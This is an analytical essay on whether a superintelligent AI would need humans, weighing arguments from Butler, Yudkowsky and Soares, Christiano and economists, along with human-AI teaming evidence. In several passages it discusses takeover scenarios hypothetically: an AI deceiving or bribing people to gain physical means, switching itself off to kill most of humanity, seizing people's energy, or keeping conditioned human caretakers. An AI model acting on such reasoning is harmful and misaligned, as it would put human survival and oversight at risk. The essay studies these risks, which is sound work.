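# Would a Superintelligent AI Need Humans, and Does Unequal Power Make Humans Dependent on It?

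## The claims and where they come from

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. None exists, as far as anyone knows, but people have argued since the nineteenth century about how machines that surpassed their makers would treat them. One hopeful answer is that the machines would need humans and so would keep them alive. A common reply is that a superintelligence would need nothing from humans, much as people can live without eating animals. Some who give that reply add that such a large gap in power would by itself make humans dependent on the machine.

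The exchange contains three claims that people often run together:

1. The no-need claim: a superintelligence would need nothing from humans.
2. The power claim: its intelligence would give it power over the world even if it began without physical means of its own.
3. The dependence claim: the difference in power alone would make humans dependent on it.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A superintelligence on a solar-powered probe with a broken radio, whose only goal is to finish a long calculation, would lose nothing if every human died tomorrow, but it would have no power over anything on Earth. A superintelligence that steered several governments by persuasion and bribery would have enormous power, but if it relied on human crews to run its power stations and chip factories, it would fail within months if they disappeared.

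Whether the weaker side depends on the stronger is also a separate question from whether the stronger side needs the weaker. Suppose a gunman forces a mechanic to repair his getaway car. The mechanic's life depends on the gunman only because of the gun, yet the gunman cannot leave without the mechanic. In the opposite case, a superintelligence moves its machinery to the asteroid belt and ignores Earth. It is far stronger than humanity and needs nothing from it, but people go on growing their own food and want nothing that it makes. (Whether they still depend on its leaving them alone is disputed. Some political philosophers call exposure to another's unchecked ability to interfere "domination", whether or not the interference ever comes.) *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends something close to the asteroid case. AGI, artificial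 general intelligence, means AI that performs at human level or above across a wide range of tasks, and a misaligned one has goals that conflict with human interests. The essay argues that such a system would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

### Need, use and care

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) observe in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that most writers on superintelligence describe it informally. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's description of a machine that can "surpass the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Social skills matter for the claim about power because a system with superhuman mathematics and a poor grasp of people might never persuade anyone to build anything for it.

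One party needs another if losing the other would set back its goals and it could not replace the other on acceptable terms. The other is merely useful if it adds something to those goals, even if a replacement is available. For example, a factory needs the only firm that makes a valve it can't run without, but each of its fifty delivery drivers is merely useful because the factory could hire another. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings.

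Whether an AI needs humans therefore depends on its goal. An AI whose goal is the happiness of particular people cannot replace those people. An AI whose goal is to have humans press an approval button also needs humans, though perhaps only to press the button. So the claim that a superintelligent AI would not need humans makes sense only for an AI whose goals are not about humans. Even where the claim is false, nothing guarantees that humans would live well.

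An AI's need for humans also changes over time, because it depends on what physical means the AI has. Physical means are whatever lets a mind change the material world, including bodies, robots, laboratories, factories and people who act for it. For an AI that starts out as software, the obvious first means are people, whom it can pay, persuade or deceive. It needs them as long as it has no other physical means. The power claim could therefore come true years before the no-need claim does, and much of the practical disagreement is about how long that interval would last.

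An AI might keep humans because it needs them, because it finds them useful or because it cares about them, in the sense that their welfare is among its goals. Need and usefulness protect humans only until the AI finds a substitute that takes fewer resources, since it no longer needs humans once it can replace them. Care can last beyond that point, as when a family goes on feeding a dog that is too old to guard the house. But intelligence doesn't automatically bring care. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently.

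According to the argument from instrumental goals, even an AI that is indifferent to humans would have reason to seek resources that humans use. Instrumental goals are goals that an agent pursues as a means to others. An AI with almost any aim would have reason to stay in operation and to acquire energy, materials and computing power, because these would help it achieve that aim. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace this reasoning to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom.

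The best-known short form of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes it in a blog exchange with him (Caplan, 2016). Yudkowsky argues that a machine that maximises paperclips need not hate anyone, but it could use the atoms in human bodies, so leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of what they take up. Caplan disputes Yudkowsky's wider case but agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

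The biophysicist Gregory Stock doubts that an AI would gain much by taking resources from humans. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock 2026), an extract from his book on AI, he points out that humans live in a thin wet film on one planet and use little energy by the standards of an advanced technological civilisation, while machines work best in a cold vacuum, so space would suit them better. This is a good reason to think the motive would be small, but an AI that neither needed nor valued people would still have it, and its only reason not to act on it would be the trouble of getting rid of them. The instrumental argument gives an AI a reason to take resources but leaves open whether it would be able to.

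### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

The claim that machines will spare humans because they need them dates back to at least 13 June 1863, when *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, published Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the signature "Cellarius". Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in the colony, described machines as a new kingdom of life and humans as breeding their own successors. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be better off for it. He reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". They would need human help to reproduce, feed, recover from breakdowns and dispose of their dead.

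Writers have often quoted the passage in a harsher form, in which the machines "rule us with a rod of iron" but do not eat us. Those words come from *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler reworked the material nine years later, not from the letter. In the novel Butler reverses the role of the kindness argument, giving it to people who are too ready to accept a dishonourable future and presenting their readiness as the danger.

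The letter is less comforting than the one sentence suggests. Butler first says that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands. A few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because nothing would please their owners more, and says they will depend completely on humans only until then. He had already put the question in its modern form, in which machines need people until they can build machines. Butler closes by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if people find such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun. The steam engines of 1863 had no intelligence, so the dependence he feared came from people having arranged their lives around the machines, not from a superior mind.

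In 2012 Kaj Sotala, a researcher working with MIRI, asked publicly for better arguments that an AI would need humans. He was preparing a survey of responses to AI risk and had only two entries for a planned category called "They Will Need Us", Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas had argued that human minds can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that no machine can prove. Sotala already had plenty of sources for the view that an AI would profit from trading with humans, but that would make humans useful rather than necessary. He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable if it destroyed them. Respondents made a handful of suggestions, including that humans could serve as a backup able to rebuild machine civilisation after a disaster, or as objects of study. Several doubted that any good argument existed.

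*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) was first published as a technical report and then in the journal *Physica Scripta*. MIRI described the report as 60 pages long with more than 250 references, and Sotala expected it to contain at least every major kind of proposal. In the journal version, the section on reasons for doing nothing has headings for the views that AI is too distant to worry about, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction would not matter, but none for the view that machines will need us. The closest argument is the one from gains from trade, which Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss under legal and economic controls. They reply that it works only if the AI could not, or would not, eliminate humans and trade with a better partner.

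The missing heading suggests that few people had made a serious case in print. It is only weak evidence that no case can be made, since people who assume machines will always need human labor have little reason to write about AI risk.

The best-known recent statement of the opposite view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025), its main claim is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book discusses humans as trading partners, and its online supplement discusses their usefulness more generally. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are almost never part of the most efficient solution to a problem. A chess program paired with a human plays better than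 the human alone but worse than the program alone, and doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. They reject the suggestion that human minds would still add variety, because a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more varied than people and take fewer resources to run.

A companion page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, considers a hypothetical AI that values symmetry. Although humans are symmetrical, the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. If it had an odd notion of symmetry on which human bodies scored very well, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer a more symmetrical one, and store the copies wherever that took the fewest resources. None of these outcomes would give the people now living a free or pleasant life. Yudkowsky and Soares make the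 same argument about truth and beauty, and conclude that an AI would keep humans alive and well only if it cared about them at least a little.

These pages contain two separate arguments. The argument that usefulness would not bring good treatment holds up even if humans stay useful for centuries. The argument that humans would not stay useful is weaker, because chess and diagnosis are tasks of judgement, and results there are little evidence about physical work such as repairing a substation. It also compares humans with the best possible alternative, which the AI would first have to build. Until the AI had done so, inefficient human workers could be worth more to it than efficient replacements that did not yet exist. This second argument therefore fits a superintelligence with mature technology much better than a new one.

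Stock's extract starts from that earlier stage. People already build server farms and power plants, expand chip production and mine rare earths, and they compete for the chance to do it. He asks why any AI would want to lose such cheap and willing servants. He then describes how one could get rid of them anyway, though he does not expect this to happen. The AI goes on serving people for a century, until it runs their transport, power, commerce and companionship and robots can do everything that humans do. Then it switches itself off. Within months 95% of the population is dead, and later the machines restart. Stock assumes the no-need claim here without supporting it, since his scenario requires the machinery to sit untended for years and then restart without help. The scenario is more useful as a picture of dependence, because the people die from having forgotten how to live without the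 system. A much less intelligent system that had been given the same functions could kill them just as surely by failing.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar sequence without the malice. AIs begin as subservient tools, gradually take on more of the work and the decisions, and become harder to replace. Their power comes from human reliance on them. The dependence claim is the reverse, that unequal power makes humans dependent, so cases of gradual reliance cannot confirm it.

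### Which evidence bears on which claim

The claim that a superintelligent AI would not need humans depends largely on how soon machines could do all the industrial work it relies on, such as mining ore, making chips and repairing power lines. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. An AI that reached this point would no longer physically need humans. Conceptual arguments also matter, because they might show that humans have something machinery could never replace. The economics of trade bears on a separate question, whether humans could still be useful to an AI that no longer needed them.

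The evidence on the power claim comes from human history and from the behavior of present AI systems that have no bodies. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Blay Whitby, a writer on the ethics of AI, who sees no consistent historical trend of the most intelligent people acquiring the most authority. Their own case for AI power also relies on software's ability to copy itself. Copies of one system might coordinate better than people do, which could bring economic and political influence even without superintelligence. If so, the careers of intelligent people are a poor guide to how AI might gain power. Incidents in which AI systems have acted through networks and through people are more relevant, although those systems fall well short of superintelligence.

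The dependence claim is about how power affects a relationship, so it draws on political and social theory and on cases where one side was much stronger than the other. The treatment of animals is more relevant to what happens to the weaker side once it is dependent, and to how much being needed, used or loved protects it, than to whether it is dependent.

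## Whether humans have anything a superintelligence could not replace

Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would need humans has to name something that only humans can supply. People have proposed at least five such things: data, evidence about how intelligence arises, a backup for machine civilisation, caretaking, and a different way of thinking. Each proposal raises the same four questions. Is the thing real? Could the AI get it more easily elsewhere? How many people would it take to supply it? Would those people have to be free and well?

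### Data, origins and backups

The online essay *AI Needs Us?* makes the fullest case that humans would be valuable as data. It assumes that a superintelligence wants to know as much as possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and a human life may have no description much shorter than itself. Some processes are also computationally irreducible, so the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. Small errors in prediction also grow quickly. According to a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, predicting the ninth collision of a billiard ball requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. An AI that destroyed humanity would therefore lose information that it could not recover with any model.

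Humans are unpredictable, but complexity in this sense measures how hard a thing is to describe, not whether anyone would want to know it. A long record of coin tosses has no short description either. One commenter on the essay argues that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted unlimited knowledge would have just as good a reason to turn human bodies into computers. The essay's author answers that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. The commenter replies that it could build things more interesting than people, since nobody designed people to be interesting. The author also warns that an unexpected human invention could upset an AI's model of the world economy, but this would matter only to an AI that still had a human economy to predict.

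An AI whose goal was to understand humans would have fewer substitutes for them. Another commenter accepts that it would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but thinks it could do without them once the simulations were accurate. An objection in the essay, borrowed from the novelist Iain M. Banks, is that a simulation that good would contain beings who hope and suffer, so switching it off would be genocide. This would deter only an AI that already cared about such beings. The AI also wouldn't need to leave people free in order to observe them. The same commenter imagines thousands of planets where real people live out their lives under a partly false sky.

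A respondent to Sotala's 2012 request for arguments proposed a narrower kind of knowledge that humans could provide. The respondent argued that many superintelligences would study their own origins closely to work out what kinds of aliens they might meet. Humans are the only species known to have built computers, and an AI could not recover a lost historical record by thinking harder, so this evidence is harder to replace than human unpredictability in general. But most of it is in genomes, fossils, archives and brains, all of which an AI could copy or store. Living people would add something, but an AI probably wouldn't need all eight billion of them, and if it wanted to see how civilisations develop, it might prefer to run experiments on them.

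Another respondent shared notes from an interview with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. According to the notes, Vinge said that keeping humans would be a kind of backup, because they would build their way up to a singularity again if all the machines disappeared. Stock also mentions people as insurance against an unforeseen crisis.

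Humans have built a technological civilisation once, so they could build one again. But they would rebuild machines in general, and an AI with a particular goal would want a successor with that same goal. People who had just outlived one superintelligence might deliberately build the next one differently. Dormant copies of the AI in shielded vaults, some of them off the planet, would restore the right system, and would do so sooner than people could. Vinge's other reported remark, that it is very hard to remove every dependency from a system that has grown piece by piece, may give an AI more reason to hesitate. An AI might not know all the ways it relied on people, so it would be prudent to keep them until it did.

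If an AI did want a human backup, it would have to treat people fairly well. They could survive the loss of the machines only if they grew their own food, ran their own workshops and remembered how to make computers. That would require a large population with a good deal of independence.

### Caretakers

An essayist writing as A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that an AI might keep humans as caretakers. A severe solar flare or electromagnetic pulse could disable the AI's computers and robots but leave people largely unharmed and able to improvise repairs. This idea has some merit, because a backup is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the main system. Even so, the essayist concedes that an AI "doesn't truly need humans". It could almost certainly design something better, and people would at most be an extra layer of protection.

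A. Nobody goes on to describe a comfortable captivity. The AI keeps the population as small as it can, since each additional person uses resources and might commit sabotage. It keeps the caretakers happy because discontented ones might rebel, and raises them to be unable to imagine any other life. It also controls who may have children, which A. Nobody considers the most likely cause of revolt. But the AI cannot condition people too thoroughly, because they would lose the ability to improvise, which is the reason it keeps them.

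Caretakers work hard to restart the AI because they can't live without it, but they starve if they fail, so they can't also serve as a backup that has to survive without it. An AI could keep both kinds of people, but humans' usefulness to it would not determine which kind it kept.

### The efficiency reply

The efficiency argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies applies to all these proposals. Their argument is about happy, healthy, free people, and it depends largely on those adjectives. An archive of brain scans contains nobody who is happy or free, and A. Nobody's caretakers are happy but not free. An AI that wanted one thing from humans could usually get it with fewer resources by leaving out whatever else humans want. This part of the reply assumes only that the AI uses resources efficiently and places no value on human welfare.

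Their further conclusion, that an AI would not keep people at all, requires more assumptions. They argue partly that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. But the number of scenarios is weak evidence of their probability unless they are all about equally likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, rather than picking goals at random. Goals that involve humans in some way should therefore turn up much more often than the count suggests, although the result might be a distorted concern for humans or a concern for some shallow imitation of them.

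Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI would keep humanity around only if people were the best means to something it wants. This assumes the AI would have to use resources to keep people alive, but people who already feed themselves only need to be left alone. An AI that wanted as much as possible of something would eventually find it worthwhile to take their land and energy, while one with modest aims might never do so.

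### What people add to a stronger machine

Diversity of thought is the only proposal that researchers have tested, at least on present systems. In its best version, humans could help a machine that is cleverer than they are, because a weaker adviser can help a stronger one if the two make different mistakes.

Chess once seemed to show that humans could add something to a stronger machine. In eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, entrants could play as humans, as programs or as "centaurs", in which a person analysed positions with a program and chose the moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human. The players said it helped to know where their program was weak.

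Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated such teams by pairing Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself. Whenever they disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, with a draw counting as half a win. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40%, Leela alone scored 35%, and the team scored 54% with a manager trained to recognise which of them to trust. The benefit shrank when the researchers substituted stronger versions of Leela, and in the more unequal teams neither manager they tested did better than Leela alone.

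They also tried an "oracle" manager that could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent. Even when the teammates were very unequal, it gained a good deal by taking the weaker player's advice on a small number of important moves. The hard part was knowing when to take that advice, and a superintelligence might be good at that. But the "human" in these teams was Maia, itself a program, so any benefit from its humanlike judgement came without a person.

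In correspondence chess, human players have been adding less and less to what engines can do. Players have days for each move and may use any engine. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, the standard book on the opening recommended castling. The engines of the time agreed because castling left White a pawn ahead, but the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to find. He writes that engines based on neural networks have since made such discoveries very difficult, and that one of his few wins in the championship final came from a clerical error. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the next final had 126 draws and no decisive games.

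A former highly ranked player argues in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* that they do, because people can still find mistakes in opening books and steer opponents into them. Draws in correspondence chess can't settle whether this is right, because if perfect play leads to a draw, even a flawless adviser couldn't produce a win. People might remain useful for longer in fields without such a limit on results. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that humans can contribute in new ways, for example by directing several programs instead of choosing moves. This helps only while people direct programs better than the machine can, and a superintelligence would surpass them at that too.

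In medicine, the results depend on how doctors use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. It also reports a second trial of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about treatment and care by 6.5 percentage points.

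*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a design meant to improve how doctors and AI work together. In its trial of 70 clinicians, the doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the model then compared the two opinions. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone had the highest average, 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract, but the difference between it and the doctors working with it was not statistically significant.

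The trial also showed how easily a second opinion loses its independence. The researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it drew on that answer anyway. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar worry that human and machine judgements in research may be correlated because both rely on the same literature and data. If people increasingly learned from AI, they would have even less to add.

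*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, which produces text and images. The table gives both papers' results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with 95% confidence intervals. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

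| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The reviews share hardly any studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The newer review's figure is less reliable than it looks, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, the researchers checked only small samples by hand, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

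For a superintelligence, the average matters less than how the results differed depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. In the 2024 review, the combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They explain that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

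The averages make these findings look more final than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same data and concluded that teams may do better when people receive explanations and find out whether their answers were right. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance.

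A larger obstacle to applying any of this to a superintelligence is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review. The losses therefore measure how much performance suffers when a weaker judge can overrule a stronger one, and a superintelligence would have no need to grant people that authority. It could listen to them and ignore most of what they said. It would then have to decide whether an occasional good suggestion justified the resources needed to keep the advisers. As the gap in ability grew, good suggestions would presumably become rarer, and a varied panel of a few thousand people might supply most of them. Those people would need some freedom, since advisers who thought as the AI had taught them to would be no use for this.

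### Reasons to spare humans that are not needs

An AI could also spare people without needing anything from them. Soares allows for this in *But why would the AI kill us?*, noting that horses outlasted their economic usefulness because some people like having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around more than it enjoyed whatever it could make from their bodies would not kill them. He doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

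Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued in exchanges with Soares that an AI might spare humans if it cared about them even very slightly. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on respecting the preferences of existing weaker beings, he says. Developers also train AI systems on human behaviour and in settings that reward kindness to people, so he sees little basis for confidence that an AI would care a million times less than humans do. Still, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because other motives could outweigh slight care or the takeover itself could be violent.

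Soares replies that there are many ways to care about a weaker being's preferences, and that most of them would turn out badly for that being. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or gradually remake them into something it liked better. He doubts that humans would do much better. If they met a young alien species, he expects they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answers that someone who is trying to help others and sees that they hate it will normally try something else or leave them alone. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep the people already alive and warp them instead of killing them.

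The opposing argument Christiano found most compelling is that human kindness evolved while human ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers continue to train AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness ever put a system at a disadvantage in training, further training could remove it. A later discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, described the dispute as unresolved. One contributor said that values inherited from humans could put an AI anywhere between Buddha and Stalin.

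How little an AI could care about humans and still preserve them depends on how much energy that would take. Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that reserved a billionth of the Sun's output for humans could leave the planet lit. If it reserved only a trillionth, it could not, and it might store people as data instead. A trillionth of a galaxy's energy would be more than enough, but the AI would have to decide what to do with Earth while it still had only one star.

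An AI might also spare humans out of caution about unknown observers, though this reason is more speculative. It might suspect that its world is a simulation built to test it, or that alien superintelligences will one day judge from its treatment of humans whether it can be trusted to keep a bargain. Sparing people would take few of its resources, and it could lose everything if it failed the test. One commenter thinks that an AI might need millions of years to become sure that it was alone. However, the AI would have to guess what an unseen observer wants, and that observer might not care about humans or might be satisfied with a well-kept archive of them.

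## Whether a superintelligence would gain by trading with humans

An AI that neither needed humans nor cared about them might still keep them if it gained from trading with them. Economists' standard reason to think it could gain is the theorem of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. According to the theorem, two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialise in what it makes at the lower opportunity cost and exchange some of it for the rest.

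### A worked example

Suppose that an AI and a human can each make two goods, A and B.

| | A in a day | or B in a day | Cost of making one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 A |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half an A |

The AI is a hundred times as fast as the human at making A and twenty-five times as fast at making B. But it gives up 2 A for every B it makes, while the human gives up only half an A. If they trade at 1 A per B, the human can spend a day making 2 B and trade them for 2 A, twice what a day spent making A would have produced. The AI gives 2 A for the 2 B, instead of the 4 A it would have given up to make them itself. The human therefore gains 1 A and the AI gains 2 A. An AI a thousand times faster than this one at making both goods would gain just as much from the trade, because it would still give up 2 A for each B it made.

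The example so far assumes that the human needs no resources to live. Suppose instead that keeping the human alive for a day takes energy with which the AI could make 5 more B. That energy is worth 10 A to the AI, while the human's whole output, 2 B, is worth at most 4 A to it. If the human has to buy the energy at its value to the AI, the AI won't willingly pay a wage high enough to cover it. If the human already owns the energy, both still do better by trading than in isolation, but the AI would do better still by taking the energy, because it would gain 10 A a day and lose only the 2 A it gained from trade. Even keeping the human as a slave would leave the AI worse off, since it would use 10 A worth of energy to get 4 A worth of work.

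With other numbers, the human could gain from the trade. If the AI could make only one more B with the energy, a day's work could pay for it. But an AI that learned to make more from the same energy would value it more highly, making it harder for the human to buy. Owning more property would help. Someone who owned twice the energy they needed could sell half and live on the rest without working, for as long as the AI respected their ownership.

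Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the less productive country five of its fifty hours of work and the more productive country one of its twenty-six. He objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, whatever happens to the land and energy that support it.

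The theorem therefore predicts peaceful trade only under four conditions. Each side has to keep its own inputs, including whatever keeps its workers alive. Force has to be impossible or use up more resources than it brings in, because the theorem compares trade with isolation, not with robbery. AI labour has to be scarce, so that using it for one task means giving up another. The gain from a deal has to exceed the effort of making and supervising it.

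Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, illustrates this last condition in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview with a law professor. He imagines an AI that wants someone to sweep its finely tuned server racks. Some parts can't be touched and others need a particular broom, so explaining the job to a human takes more effort than doing it. In the worked example, the AI gains 2 A from a day's trade, but it could make that much by itself in just under half an hour. If instructing the human and checking the work took longer than that, the AI would be better off without the trade.

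### Scarce computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), the economist Noah Smith made an influential case that people could keep well-paid work even if machines were better at everything. He argues that people often pay someone to do a job they could do better themselves, because their own time is limited. AI isn't short of time in this way, but it needs computing power, which will always be finite and which human brains and muscles don't use.

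In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the value of whatever the human does instead. The first arrangement therefore produces more as long as the human's other work is worth less than $1,200, even though the AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine.

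Technologists often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a society with more AI would be richer and would find more uses for computing power, so the value of its best use would keep rising "without limit". However cheap computing power became, someone would still have to choose how to use it.

Smith acknowledges that energy is the weak point of the argument. People need energy too, so if AI's owners could turn any amount of it into more computing power, they might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. He thinks other things may limit computing power first. The cost of building a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. But people run today's chip industry, and a superintelligence able to automate it might remove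 many of its bottlenecks. Land, materials and energy would then matter more.

When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had only called this outcome possible. He now presents the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. He also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. His argument therefore explains how governments that remain in charge could preserve human work, but it gives no reason why an AI outside their control would leave that energy for people.

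Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* defends the same basic idea, arguing that the two limits are different enough to keep people in work. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replies that Smith applies a simplified model too far outside the situations it was built for. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects more narrowly that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while most of them lost their jobs and wages collapsed. This objection is hard to answer because the theorem shows who should do which task but doesn't show whether anyone can live on the pay.

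Smith's example also obscures a limit on wages. Hiring a human to sweep server racks saves only the computing power that sweeping would take. If a simple robot with a cheap chip could do the job, the human is competing with that robot, however valuable the superintelligence's time may be.

### What growth models find

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what people would earn once machines could do all work. He makes two main assumptions: every kind of valuable work, including physical work done through machines, takes a finite amount of computing power, and the total supply of computing power grows without limit. He also distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which does not have to.

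In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. If only humans did some essential task while computing power kept growing, that task would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers for it too. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory, although one might expect comparative advantage to divide the bottlenecks between humans and machines. Restrepo notes that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise completely. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price.

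In the worked example, this would raise the price of a B to 2 A. The human would then earn 4 A a day, the most that the AI would ever pay. This is exactly what the AI could make in the twenty-fifth of a day that the human's work saves it. Restrepo reaches the same result for a whole economy. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

output = *p* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *p* is what one unit of computing power produces. Each person earns *p* times the computing power needed to replicate their own work. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate them.

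Wages therefore stay above zero, but labour's share of income, *H* divided by *Q* + *H*, shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. At that level, eight billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power, even using the higher estimate for the brain.

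Restrepo's basic model contradicts Smith's claim that the value of AI's best use rises without limit. Once there is enough computing power, doubling it doubles output, so each unit keeps producing the same amount and wages level off. In another version of the model, AI does scientific research, and better technology makes both computing power and human work more productive. Restrepo's equation for that version implies that wages would keep rising, though more slowly than output. Smith could therefore be right that wages keep growing, but better technology would have to drive the growth because more computing power alone would not.

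Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. A representative group could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before AI. If markets pay people what their work adds to output, total wages can't fall below that level. But he notes that this result assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If energy or land is also scarce, people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for it, just as the human does in the worked example.

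Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources. This reply is sound if owners keep what they own, but his model does not include theft. It also treats the supply of human skill as fixed and does not account for the resources people need to stay alive.

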